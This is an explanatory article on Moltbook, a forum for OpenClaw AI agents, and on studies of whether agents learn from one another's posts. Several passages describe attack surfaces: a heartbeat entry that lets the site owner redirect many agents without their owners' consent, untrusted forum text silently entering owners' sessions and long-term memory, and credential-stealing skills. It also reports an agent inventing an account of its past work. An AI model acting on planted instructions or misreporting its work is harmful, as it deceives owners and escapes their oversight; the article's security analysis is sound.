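# Skill-sharing and self-improvement communities among AI assistant agents

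## What skill-sharing between assistant agents is and how it works

Skill-sharing between assistant agents is the exchange of instructions, scripts, routines and lessons among AI programs that each do tasks for a different person. The best-known place for it is Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that the accounts are for AI agents and people can only watch. In one post, an agent explains how it turned a doctor's newsletter into a podcast, and in another, an agent describes how it keeps notes to keep track of its work. Other agents vote and comment on the posts.

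Some observers think the agents teach one another. Others think the agents' posts don't change the agents that read them. A third group accepts that agents change over time, but attributes this to their owners and to the instructions the platform sends out. Judging between these views requires knowing which parts of an agent can change and how a stranger's post could affect those parts.

### The parts of an assistant agent

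An assistant agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, files and a schedule to do tasks for one person, its owner. On its own, a language model only produces text. In the loop, the surrounding software reads that text, carries out the action it specifies (such as opening a web page, running a command or sending an email) and returns the result as text, which the model uses to work out its next step. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the engineering of such systems, describes this cycle as thought, action and observation, and points out the limitation that every new task starts from an empty context. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment. Anything the agent will need for a later task must therefore be kept in storage that the software can load again.

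Contexts also fill up, so in a long session the software replaces the older part of the exchange with a summary, a step engineers call compaction or context compression. Zhu and colleagues warn that a bad summary does damage nobody notices. If it drops a condition the owner stated at the start, the original wording is gone and the model continues without that condition.

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, open-source software by the programmer Peter Steinberger that links a language model to its owner's messaging apps. It was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, which gave the forum its name. On January 30, the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that the two-month-old project had over 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Zhu and colleagues report that within weeks of its release, hundreds of thousands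 of people had connected it to their email, calendars and files. Owners choose the underlying model, which may be Claude, GPT, Gemini or an open one. They can also set the agent's character and aims in a file named SOUL.md (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*).

Three further parts of OpenClaw matter for skill-sharing: skills, memory files and the heartbeat.

A skill is a folder that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. It contains a file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. The file must begin with a name and a description, and the rest is instructions in ordinary prose. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills*, the model first gets only a list of each skill's name, description and location, and it can open the full file when a task calls for it. Each skill adds roughly a hundred characters to the list, plus the length of those entries,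 so an agent can have many skills without giving the model much extra text to read. OpenClaw also leaves out any skill that declares a requirement the machine does not meet, such as a particular program or an access key, so a skill that works for one agent may never be listed for another.

Owners and agents get skills written by others from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory. A single command copies a skill into the agent's workspace, the folder that holds the agent's files, and the skill becomes available in the next session. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub had more than 3,000 skills in February 2026.

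Memory files are text files in which the agent keeps notes to read in later sessions. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the model remembers only what it has saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". A file named MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and OpenClaw loads it at the start of each session. Dated daily notes hold the rest. OpenClaw also loads the notes for today and yesterday when a session starts, while older notes stay on disk, where the agent can find them only by searching. A background process called "dreaming" reviews recent material on a schedule, scores it partly by how often the agent has had to look it up, and moves what qualifies into MEMORY.md.

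The heartbeat is a timer and checklist that make an agent act without a request. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour under some Anthropic log-ins. Each time the timer fires, the software sends the model a standard message telling it to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. A typical checklist has the agent scan the inbox for anything urgent and check in with its owner during the day. OpenClaw has a separate scheduler, cron, for jobs that must run at exact times.

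### Moltbook

An agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill. The owner sends the agent a link to a file on moltbook.com and asks the agent to follow it. The file, which Willison quotes, contains commands that save Moltbook's instructions in the agent's skills folder. It also has commands for registering an account, reading the feed, posting, commenting and creating submolts, which are topic communities like Reddit's subreddits. The agent signs up and gives its owner a claim link, and the owner confirms the account by posting on Twitter.

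The same file includes an instruction to add an entry to the agent's heartbeat checklist. Under that entry, if at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent should fetch another file from moltbook.com and follow the instructions in it. Whoever controls the site can therefore change, several times a day, what a very large number of agents do, without asking their owners. Willison remarked that people had better hope the site's owner never betrayed them or got hacked.

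Moltbook grew quickly but briefly after it began on January 27, 2026. Chen and colleagues, in their study of agents as informal learners, counted 38,732 posts on January 31. On February 9 there were 57,113, but 89% of those were spam, which the site later deleted. Within three weeks the site reported more than 2.8 million registered agents. On March 10 Meta agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research unit under the deal. The companies did not disclose the price, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Meta has since released its own assistant agent, Muse. In October 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that he wanted billions of Muses working together in one network "as quickly as possible".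 Yildirim (2026), in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, observed that it is unclear what the Muses would do together.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) gives the fullest count of activity, covering the site's first day until October 6, 2026. In that period, 184,909 active agents wrote 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments in 33,324 submolts. Most of those agents are no longer active. The number active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten. By October the forum still got about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time.

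The number of registered accounts, which runs into the millions, is a poor guide to activity. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that the active agents in their data made up about 12% of an early official figure of 1.5 million accounts. Measured against the 2.8 million accounts of mid-February, the share is under 7%. They also cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced the 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Wiz found that Moltbook could not check whether an agent was behind an account or stop a script from registering thousands of accounts. Comment totals are also unreliable, because about half of all the stored comments were on the fewer than 1% of posts in the collection that spam bots had flooded.

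### What the agents exchange

The best-known skill tutorial on the forum is "Built an email-to-podcast skill today". The agent that posted it works for a family physician who receives a medical newsletter by email every day. He wanted to listen to it on his way to work, so he and the agent built a skill that turns the email into a podcast. Another agent could obtain the skill itself, if the files are available, or take only the idea and write its own version.

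Agents also share memory tips, which concern how an agent runs rather than any one task. An early example, written in Chinese, was for a time the second-most-upvoted post on Moltbook. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a collection of posts from the forum's first days with commentary, the agent complained about context compression, called its constant forgetting "embarrassing" and admitted it had registered a second account because it had lost track of the first. It then listed its own ways of coping and asked whether other agents had found better ones. The replies were about equally in Chinese and English, with one in Indonesian.

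The third example is a self-improvement routine. In mid-February an agent posted "150 runs later: What a recursive self-improvement loop actually looks like". A scheduled job wakes the agent every 15 minutes. The agent reads a plan, does the next unfinished item, ticks it off and logs the run. When the list is empty, it writes a new plan. At that pace, 150 runs take about a day and a half. AI researchers normally reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that redesign themselves into more capable ones, whereas this is closer to a scheduled to-do list. The routine is easy to copy, though, and could affect how much an agent gets done.

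Chen and colleagues name m/todayilearned and m/builds as skill-sharing submolts in the paper on agents teaching each other, and describe m/agents as a place for technical skills in the informal-learners paper. Every new agent joins m/todayilearned, which is one of five default communities. But the specialised submolts get a small share of the traffic. In the informal-learners data, which run to February 16, m/agents had 3,438 posts, while the catch-all m/general had 152,196, about two thirds of the total. Much of the skill-sharing therefore takes place among greetings, jokes and speculation about consciousness.

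Moltbook also has smaller rivals, including The Colony and The Collectives. The Collectives appeared in October 2026, claiming to be the better Moltbook, according to ClawBeat's *dont Show HN* (2026), a machine-written notice. De Marzo and colleagues drew their data from Moltbook alone, as did Chen and colleagues in both their papers.

Most of the agents appeared to run on the same model, and Astral Codex Ten raised the question early on of why one would know a trick that another did not. The most likely answer is that different things have happened to them. For example, Willison found a post on m/todayilearned in which an agent reported that it could now operate its owner's Android phone from a remote server, opening apps, tapping and swiping, and linked to a setup guide. Any copy of the same model might have worked out the method if asked, but this agent had a phone to try it on and could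 report that the method worked.

The Android post also shows how hard it is to tell whether shared knowledge came from an agent or its owner. By the agent's own account, the owner had installed the phone-control skill and connected the phone. The physician's podcast was likewise a joint product. Owners can always tell their agents what to post, from a general topic to the exact words. Astral Codex Ten argued that comments arrive too fast for people to be supplying all of the text word for word, but cautioned that any especially interesting post might have begun with a human.

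### How a post can change the agent that reads it

On the default settings, OpenClaw sends an agent the heartbeat message every half hour. If the owner has installed the Moltbook skill, the model finds the Moltbook entry in its checklist and compares the time with the note of its last visit. Seven times out of eight, no visit is due. On the eighth, the model fetches Moltbook's current instructions, requests the feed and receives a batch of posts, which enter its context as text. The podcast tutorial could be among them.

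The post can affect the agent immediately, because what a language model writes depends on everything in its context. The agent may leave a comment that uses the tutorial's terms. It may even suggest a podcast the next time its owner mentions a newsletter, because by default a heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversation. A March 2026 security paper, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, treats this shared session as a design flaw. Text from social platforms, email or news feeds can enter the context that the agent uses for its owner, often with no clear mark of its source, and from there enter memory. The paper focuses on hostile or false material, but a useful tip would get into context and memory the same way.

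Whether the effect lasts depends on what becomes of the text, and there are three possibilities.

The agent may forget what it read. This happens when the session ends, or compaction reduces the afternoon's reading to a line or nothing, and nothing was saved to a file. The agent may have left an enthusiastic comment on Moltbook that other agents can still read, but it will be no better prepared for the next newsletter than before.

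The agent may instead save something to a memory file. It can choose to add a line to the day's notes. Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw also runs a silent extra turn that reminds the model to write down anything important. A line in the daily notes loads automatically for two days at most. After that, the agent has to search for it, unless dreaming promotes it to MEMORY.md, which loads in every session. A borrowed routine, like the 15-minute loop, would also be saved in a file, as a new entry in HEARTBEAT.md or as a scheduled job with a plan to work through.

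OpenClaw now tries to keep strangers' text out of long-term memory. Dreaming promotes only material that comes from the owner or the agent itself, and drops whatever the software has marked as untrusted. OpenClaw's *memory architecture* page, from July 2026, acknowledges a gap in this filter. The software classes material by who sent the message that started the turn, and does not track where the content came from within that turn. If an owner asks the agent to see what is new on Moltbook and the agent writes a summary, the software classes the summary with the owner's material, even though every fact in it came from other agents. This is a security weakness, but it is also one of the few ways that what agents learn from each other on a forum could reach long-term memory. These rules describe the software in the second half of 2026, and the agents that joined Moltbook in large numbers in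 January ran earlier versions.

Finally, the post may lead to a skill. The agent or its owner installs the files from ClawHub, or the agent writes its own SKILL.md modeled on the tutorial. From the next session on, the new skill appears in the list the model gets at the start, and the model can open the directions and follow them when a newsletter arrives. This outcome changes the most of the three, because a skill can contain working scripts as well as advice. A skill in the workspace also takes precedence over any skill of the same name that came with OpenClaw.

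On none of these routes do the model's weights change. The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model turns its context into text, and reading a forum does not touch them. All the change is in files. It follows that an owner can undo a lesson by deleting the file that holds it, and can pass it to another agent by copying the file. If the owner switches to a different model, the notes and skills stay. (Forum posts might one day enter the training data of a future model, and Astral Codex Ten expected AI companies to think hard before allowing that. It would be a decision by a company, affecting every agent on the new model at once, and not a case of one agent learning from another.)

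### Where the owner can intervene

An owner has some control at every point along this path. The person who sends the agent the link normally decides whether it goes to Moltbook at all. Afterwards the owner can delete the Moltbook entry from HEARTBEAT.md, restrict heartbeats to certain hours, or turn them off by setting the interval to zero. The owner can also have each heartbeat run in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. OpenClaw offers this setting mainly to save money, since it can cut a run from around 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to between 2,000 and 5,000, but it also keeps forum posts out of the session in which the owner gives the agent work.

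Memory files are plain text, so the owner can open them and delete whatever looks wrong. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes two controls that work in bulk. One keeps chosen sessions out of future dreaming. The other removes entries that the software can trace to chosen sessions and stops it from taking them in again. The developers caution that neither control erases everything an agent has seen or written.

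Some of the skills on offer are malicious, and the developers advise treating any third-party skill as untrusted code and reading it before enabling it. An owner can switch off a single skill by changing one line in the settings, or run risky tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can do less harm.

It is unclear how many owners use these controls. People install an assistant that starts work on its own so that they don't have to supervise it, and a note it saves overnight may sit in its files for weeks before anyone looks. But the controls still make it harder to tell why an agent's behavior has changed. If an agent behaves differently after a month on Moltbook, its owner may have edited its character file, installed a skill or changed its model during that month, and outside observers can't see any of this.

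### What would count as learning

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of what might be called learning in an agent. The lowest is talk, meaning posts and comments that look like peer learning, in which one agent explains and others confirm, extend or ask questions. The next is operational adaptation, where an agent changes what it does because of an exchange, for example by saving information to its persistent memory. The highest is cognitive learning, which they describe as genuine understanding or the acquisition of a skill. They place their study at the level of talk, with some evidence of adaptation, and make no claim about cognitive learning.

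Even the evidence of adaptation is weak. It consists of agents referring back to earlier posts in the community, which an agent can do because it saved the post, because the post is still in its context, or because the post has just reappeared in the feed. The researchers coded one comment in their sample, "Saving this to my local learnings", as an application of shared knowledge. It may be one, but language models are trained on many human comments that promise to bookmark something, so an agent could write this without saving anything. Checking would require access to the agent's files, which Moltbook's public data do not include.

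The difficulty with cognitive learning is that forum data can't show whether a language model that follows a new SKILL.md has understood anything, because that depends on what understanding is. An experiment can, however, test whether the agent gets better results on later tasks. The experimenter gives the agent another agent's material, waits for a new session, and assigns work that the material ought to help with. The experimenter then compares the results with those the same agent gets without the material, using the same model and the same owner's files.

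This test is stricter than checking what an agent has stored. A saved note can be wrong, irrelevant, or lost among the daily files. A listed skill can go unused for months because no task calls for it, and a bad one can make the work worse. The improvement must also last, so an agent fails the test if it does well only while the post is still in its context, which it loses when the session ends.

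The podcast skill would pass if another agent, asked to turn a newsletter into audio, did it more reliably with the borrowed files than by working the job out alone. That is a real hurdle, because a capable model may do the job well unaided. The agent that wrote in Chinese about its memory would pass if, some weeks after taking a peer's advice, it lost fewer of its owner's instructions to compression. The test for the 15-minute loop is how much of the plan the agent completes properly. The log of 150 runs can't show this, since the agent ticks off its own items.

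## The case that agents on these forums teach one another

The fullest case that agents teach one another comes from Eason Chen of Carnegie Mellon University and several co-authors, education researchers who studied Moltbook much as they might study a classroom. In a February 2026 paper, they counted posts and categorized comments on Moltbook. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) added a month of daily observation on Moltbook and several other forums.

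Chen and colleagues start from the premise that students seldom teach each other well unless a teacher assigns roles, sets criteria for good work and steers the discussion. Moltbook gave agents only a place to post, votes and a reputation score, with no curriculum. Yet within days agents were posting things they had built, and other agents were confirming, criticising and extending them. The researchers conclude that agents on these platforms "teach each other in concrete and traceable ways".

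Agents also have an advantage over students because they can post working files, whereas a student who explains how to solve an equation can't hand over the ability to solve it. The March paper describes skill files as portable modules of behavior that other agents can install and refine. In a larger study of 231,080 posts, Chen and colleagues describe a cycle in which agents pick up skills on real jobs, share them through directories like ClawHub and discuss them on Moltbook. If that is right, much of the learning would happen outside the comment threads, where forum readers can't see it.

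### How agents replied to each other's tutorials

The February study covers 28,683 posts from a 12-day period, excluding automated spam. The researchers used words in the titles to sort the posts into three groups: procedural posts, which explain how to do or build something; conceptual posts, which deal with theories and frameworks; and everything else. Only 1,755 posts, about 6%, were procedural, but they averaged 181.2 comments each, compared with 44.0 for conceptual posts and 51.4 for the rest. If comments measure interest, agents were far more interested in procedural posts than in the other two groups.

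The researchers then read 138 comments from five threads. Two people coded them independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.78. The most common type was validation (22%), in which the commenter confirmed that the post was right or useful. Another 18% of comments extended the post with further knowledge, and 12% reported putting it to use. Questions made up 8%, reflections on the agent's own thinking 7%, and spam 19%. Commenters tended to confirm a point before adding to it, and they validated each other about as often as people in human learning communities do.

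About two thirds of the sampled comments responded to the post in one of the five ways just listed, which is respectable for an open forum in its first two weeks. But many such responses take an agent no effort. Astral Codex Ten reported that the most-upvoted post of the forum's first days described a coding job, and that agents commenting on it called it "Brilliant", "fantastic" and "solid work". The blogger also told his own agent to take part, and it wrote comments much like the others. So a newcomer that has learned nothing from the forum can write comments that the February study coded as validation, and probably most of the other kinds too.

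Agents rarely asked for help, and statements outnumbered questions by 11.4 to 1. On human learning forums, questions usually start the discussion. Chen and colleagues treat the ratio as a difference from human peer learning, not as evidence that agents don't learn from one another. They also found that the few questions earned more upvotes than statements did.

Agents may still be teaching one another even though they ask few questions. Many people find answers on Stack Overflow, the programmers' question site, without ever posting there, and an agent that finds a clear tutorial may likewise have nothing to ask. But a question shows what the asker didn't know, and with so few questions it is hard to tell whether the tutorials reached any agent that needed them.

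### The comments that report using a lesson

Application comments matter most for whether agents learn, because an agent that has applied a lesson has done more than agree with it. Only about 17 of the 138 comments (12%) are of this type. One of them reads "Saving this to my local learnings". If the agent did save the lesson, that would matter, because only a saved lesson outlasts the session.

The phrase "local learnings" may also be literal. *Self improving agent*, a ClawHub skill made for OpenClaw, adds a folder named .learnings to the agent's workspace. The folder has one file for corrections, knowledge gaps and best practices, another for failed commands, and a third for feature requests. An agent with this skill would have these files on its own machine and instructions to write in them.

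However, nothing connects the commenter to that skill, and even an agent with the skill can post such a comment without writing to the folder. The February study did not track whether this agent saved the tip or used it.

Agents' reports of success are no more reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, an essay from the forum's first week, discusses a post in which an agent thanked another for a workflow and described how much it had helped. The blogger at first thought this was a good example of the forum having a real effect, until he noticed the agent's claim that it "used to spend weeks" debating the right architecture. Agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks, and none could work on a design problem for that long. The agent had made up at least its account of how it worked before, and a coder who had only the text might well have counted the post as application.

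The same essay has a better example of one agent influencing another. An agent called AI-Noon, whose owner uses it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, had been commenting on the issues of the day from the perspective of Islamic philosophy. Eudaemon_0, one of the forum's best-known agents, took up the concepts of *ikhlas* (sincerity) and its opposite, *riya* (showing off), and made them central to its thinking about how agents should behave. It then brought them up everywhere, so AI-Noon's influence clearly persisted in its writing.

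However, the Astral Codex Ten blogger knew of no other agent that had done anything like it, and suspected a technical cause. Eudaemon_0's owner had built a messaging app for agents, which may have kept AI-Noon's messages in Eudaemon_0's prompt permanently. AI-Noon would still have changed Eudaemon_0, but the change wasn't much of an improvement. The blogger described the result as an obsession, and thought agents needed something between forgetting an idea at once and always having it in view.

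### How much of the interest comes from two posts

The average of 181.2 comments on procedural posts is a poor guide to how many an ordinary post gets, because a few posts on Moltbook get most of the comments. The February study reports a Gini coefficient of 0.91 for comments, on a scale where 0 means every post gets the same number and 1 means a single post gets them all. Human communities typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

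The paper doesn't calculate how much of the procedural lead comes from a few posts, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The 1,755 posts averaged 181.2 comments each, or about 318,000 in total. The email-to-podcast tutorial alone had 74,000 of these, or 23%.

A second post, with about 104,000 comments, warned that a SKILL.md file is like an unsigned program, with nothing to prove who wrote it. The team's larger study lists this post under security, but the February paper's title-keyword rule appears to count it as procedural, even though it isn't a tutorial. If so, these two posts received 56% of all comments in the procedural group, and the other 1,753 posts average about 80 comments each.

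Procedural posts still come out ahead, but their mean falls from about three and a half times that of the "other" posts to about one and a half times. The comparison is biased against them, because the other two groups still include their most popular posts.

The researchers' statistical test also suggests that the lead is real. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which replaces each post's comment count with its rank. A post with 74,000 comments then counts for hardly more than the post ranked just below it, so one or two such posts can't produce the result by themselves. The difference was highly significant (H = 312.7, p < .001), but with nearly 29,000 posts, even a slight difference would be. A common measure of effect size divides H by the number of posts minus one. If the test covered the whole sample, that comes to about 0.01, which means that the type of post explains about 1% of the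 variation in ranks. Procedural posts do tend to get more comments, but knowing that a post is procedural barely helps predict how many it will get.

The researchers had filtered out spam posts, but 19% of the comments they sampled and coded from the remaining posts were spam. Spam was probably more common in the forum as a whole. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 51.2% of the comments in an early collection were exact duplicates of templates, one of which appeared 10,637 times. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), daily comments peaked at 4.4 million on February 5, during the period of Chen's February study. That day accounted for almost two fifths of all comments in the forum's first 60 days.

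The podcast tutorial looks suspicious. By the time of the larger study, it had 76,384 comments but only 2,413 upvotes. If every comment had come from a different agent, the number of commenters would have equaled more than 60% of the agents active in the forum's busiest week. More likely, a smaller number of accounts commented repeatedly. De Marzo and colleagues found that pattern in the threads they removed as spam, where a few automated accounts had posted repetitive text, often stopping at a suspiciously round total such as 1,005 or 2,005 comments.

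Even honest comments partly depend on which posts the site shows agents. The February paper suggests that Moltbook's "hot" page, which ranks posts by popularity, may add to the inequality. Agents that visit on a timer and read the top of the feed will keep finding and commenting on the same few posts, whether or not those posts are useful.

### A month on several forums

The March paper is less exposed to these problems because it relies on reading posts rather than counting comments. It followed Moltbook, The Colony (a forum for longer reflective writing), 4claw (a forum for anonymous debate) and other sites every day for a month, logging notable posts and looking for recurring themes.

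One of their examples is a workflow for test-driven development, in which a programmer first writes a test and then writes code until the test passes. Language models make this awkward because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time, so a test that expects one exact answer will sometimes fail when nothing is wrong. An agent posted a version of the method adapted to such unpredictable systems. Agents could plausibly learn this from each other. Every recent model has learned ordinary test-driven development in training, but finding out which adaptations work in practice may take trial and error that only some agents have done.

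The podcast tutorial, too, received feedback specific enough to act on, as well as praise. Other agents commented repeatedly on chunking (splitting a long text into pieces that the software can handle) and on tailoring the result to the listener. The tutorial's author would have been best placed to benefit, since it already had a working skill and an owner who used it daily, but Chen and colleagues don't report whether it changed anything in response. Agents also responded quickly to news of a skill that stole login credentials, and within a day one of them had shared a tool for checking skills.

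The paper's most ambitious example is a chain of three posts about memory, all among the five highest-ranked in one 24-hour period. The first argued that memory systems record what happened but lose the judgment behind decisions. In the second, an agent reported that rereading its own notes had given it false recollections: "i accidentally gaslit myself with my own memory files". The third drew on cognitive science to argue that forgetting improves retrieval by filtering out what no longer matters. Chen and colleagues see the posts as an uncoordinated progression in which agents read and built on one another's ideas.

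That may be what happened, but agents had been posting about memory since the forum opened, and three popular posts on a favorite topic could appear on the same day even if none of the posters had read the others. The paper's better evidence is the timing and order of the replies between the posts. The paper also acknowledges that the chain may reproduce patterns from human forums that the models saw in training. It does not report any agent that began pruning its notes, which is the effect to look for if the third post persuaded anyone.

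An account named ColonistOne, which had registered on more than 130 agent platforms, distinguished "places", where participants have real conversations and change their minds, from "forms", where agents submit content and get no meaningful response. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can judge the quality of an exchange. ColonistOne was also complaining that many of these platforms have little or no real exchange.

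The authors call the March study exploratory and meant to generate research questions. One person coded the material, and no second rater checked the coding. Because the logs recorded notable posts, the examples show that detailed exchanges took place but not how common they were. The authors also run their own agents and take part in these communities. This gave them a close view of how owners set agents up, and it is the basis for their separate argument that owners learn from their agents, but it also gave them a stake in finding the communities worthwhile. They acknowledge the risk of bias and say they tried to limit it by comparing platforms and marking which claims rested on their own experience.

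The February paper similarly warns that what looks like peer learning may come from training data, prompts or the design of the site, and estimates that people were steering 15–20% of the agents to some degree. It compares Moltbook with published figures for human communities rather than with a human forum built the same way. An OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.5 also helped collect the data and write the analysis code.

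### Whether agents converged on the same memory files

The March paper reports that a large proportion of agents had come to organise their memory in much the same way. They kept a curated file of long-term insights, daily logs of raw observations, notes on how particular tools were set up, and separate skill files for reusable procedures. This could be strong evidence of peer learning. A memory layout is a lasting change to an agent's files, and if agents with different owners had adopted the same layout after discussing their setups, the forum would be a natural explanation.

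OpenClaw, however, supplies this layout from the start. Its *AGENTS.md* (2026), a template of standing instructions for an agent's workspace, dates from January 6, three weeks before Moltbook opened. The template prescribes all four parts of the supposed convergence: daily notes, MEMORY.md, skills and a TOOLS.md file for tool settings. The agent must also write down any lesson it learns, in the relevant skill if there is one. The slogan "Text > Brain", which the March paper describes as a community norm, is a line in the template, so an agent that repeated it on Moltbook may have been quoting its own instructions.

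Chen and colleagues largely accept this. In their discussion of limitations, they name OpenClaw's defaults as a likely cause and write that agents "evolved from a common starting point rather than converging toward one". They still think agents adapted somewhat, because the community argued about alternatives to the default. In one of their two examples, an agent claimed to have cut its token use by 95% with caching and vector search, which finds notes by meaning rather than by matching words. In the other, an agent proposed three layers of memory: the active thread, distilled registers and core directives.

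Both alternatives are closer to the default than they sound. The January template already directs agents to a search tool called qmd and lists three commands for it, including one for vector search. The three layers roughly correspond to the daily notes, MEMORY.md and SOUL.md. Agents may well have improved on OpenClaw's design, and an owner might welcome a cheaper way to search old notes, but the agents started from that design. The paper does not show that other agents adopted the improvements.

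A better test would begin with a layout that the template doesn't include, find the first agent to describe it, and check whether it later appeared in the files of agents that had read the post. Comparing agents on different software would also help, but Moltbook is a poor place to do it because De Marzo and colleagues describe all the agents in their data as built on OpenClaw. Researchers would have to allow for changes to the template too. The current version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* keeps the daily notes and MEMORY.md but has agents record local tool settings in AGENTS.md itself. If many agents now keep their settings there, the software update is the obvious explanation.

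Even if a layout spread, that would not show that it helps. Neither the February study nor the March one measured how well any agent did its owner's work before and after it took something from another agent. The 95% saving is the agent's own figure. To know whether the new system was an improvement, someone would have to check that the agent still found the right note while reading a twentieth as much text.

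## The case that agents talk without influencing one another

Agents that learn from one another should behave differently afterwards, but on Moltbook outsiders can follow only what agents post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the most direct test of whether those posts change. It covers 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments, from the forum's launch to February 8. The researchers checked whether agents wrote differently after other agents voted on their posts, or after commenting on another agent's post. On average they did not, a result the researchers call "interaction without influence".

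### Three tests of influence

All three tests use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two posts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is 0 for identical posts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. Two posts about newsletters will be closer to each other than to a post about Islamic philosophy. Averaging the embeddings of several of an agent's posts gives a center, which represents what the agent was writing about at the time.

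The simplest test measures how far an agent's posts drift over time. The researchers split the posts of each agent with at least ten into an early half and a late half, then measured the distance between the centers of the two halves. Most agents drifted only a little. Those that posted most drifted least, partly because an average over hundreds of posts is steadier than an average over five. The stronger evidence is that the agents that did drift went in no common direction and were as likely to move away from the forum's overall center as towards it.

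Drift doesn't show what caused a change, so the researchers also looked at votes. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten. Within each group they picked out the three posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the popular ones. They call the measure Net Progress:

NP = Δbot − Δtop

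Δtop is the change in the agent's distance from its well-received posts between one group and the next, and Δbot is the same measure for its poorly received posts. Suppose an agent gets upvotes for posts about automation scripts and none for posts about consciousness. If its distance from the posts about scripts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, Δtop is −0.05. If its distance from the posts about consciousness rises from 0.30 to 0.34, Δbot is 0.04. NP is then 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09, and the positive value means the agent is moving towards what the forum liked.

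To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the scores within each group and calculated NP again. The real values centered on zero, and their distribution was almost the same as the shuffled one. They got the same result when they compared the wording of posts instead of the meaning.

The comment test comes closest to measuring peer learning. For each comment, the researchers compared the post the agent had commented on with the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment and the 20 it wrote after. If an agent commented on the podcast tutorial and then began to write about newsletters and audio, its later posts would be closer to the tutorial than its earlier ones. Agents across the forum might have taken up that subject on the same day, so the researchers ran the same comparison with random posts from that day that the agent had not commented on. The changes in similarity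 again centered on zero and were much like those for the random posts.

Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or posts worth reading. Thirty got no comments, and only one drew comments that named real accounts or posts. If the forum had well-known teachers, more agents should have been able to name one. But with so few answers, the result may reflect how seldom agents reply to strangers more than what they remember.

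### What these tests could have missed

The researchers plot their results as distributions but don't report an average effect or a margin of error. A small effect might have been missed in these plots, although a large one would have been easy to see.

Another problem with the vote test is that the forum gave agents little feedback to follow. Chen and colleagues counted an average of about 2.4 upvotes per post in the first eleven days. In a group of ten posts, the choice between tied posts is arbitrary, and the top three may be only a vote or two ahead of the bottom three, a gap so small that a human writer would hardly change subject over it either.

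In the comment test, an agent needs 40 posts to fill both windows, but the average author in the data wrote between seven and eight, so the result applies mainly to unusually busy accounts. The 18,285 agents that commented averaged about 100 comments each, though three accounts wrote a quarter of the total. An agent that comments on a hundred posts about different things can't shift its next 20 posts towards all of them. The test would probably detect an agent that was as taken with another's ideas as Eudaemon_0 was with AI-Noon's, but would probably miss one that took a single useful tip from a thread and went on posting as before.

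### Comments that answer no one

Chen and colleagues, who made the fullest case for peer learning on Moltbook, also supplied some of the best evidence against it. In their study of 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments, they found that 93% of the comments answered the original post rather than another comment. On Reddit, replies to other comments make up 30–50% of the total. Moltbook's comments were longer than Reddit's, averaging 289 characters in the first phase and 518 by mid-February, compared with 150–200 on Reddit. Agents typically left a long comment under a post and didn't continue the discussion, a pattern the researchers call "parallel monologue".

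The study's method may exaggerate a little how often comments answer the post itself. Moltbook's interface provided at most the first 100 comments on each post, and early comments are more likely to answer the post. But in the last week of the study, when most posts had far fewer than 100 comments, about 92% of comments still did.

By then agents had fewer comments to answer. Posts averaged 31.7 comments up to February 6, 8.3 over the next three days and 1.7 from February 10 to 16, when more than half received none. Spam doesn't explain the continued decline, because it made up only about 2% of posts after the site's deletions. Agents were still writing around 4,000 posts a day. The post about the 15-minute self-improvement loop appeared in that last week and drew 26 comments, while the podcast tutorial from the first days had more than 76,000. How-to posts were the most discussed kind at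 the start, averaging 47.5 comments. By the end they averaged 2.2, slightly fewer than posts about consciousness and identity.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the novelty wore off and the agents went back to their usual tasks. The early totals also included many automated comments, so part of the collapse may reflect the departure of accounts that would not have learned anything anyway. Either way, peers were far less likely to correct or improve a tutorial posted in mid-February.

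Most comments also had little to do with the posts above them. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) compared about 50,000 comments with their posts and with random posts, and found that 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post they appeared under. A comment can be relevant without repeating any words, so the researchers also measured similarity using embeddings. Of the comments that shared no content words with their post, only 29% were meaningfully closer to it than to random posts.

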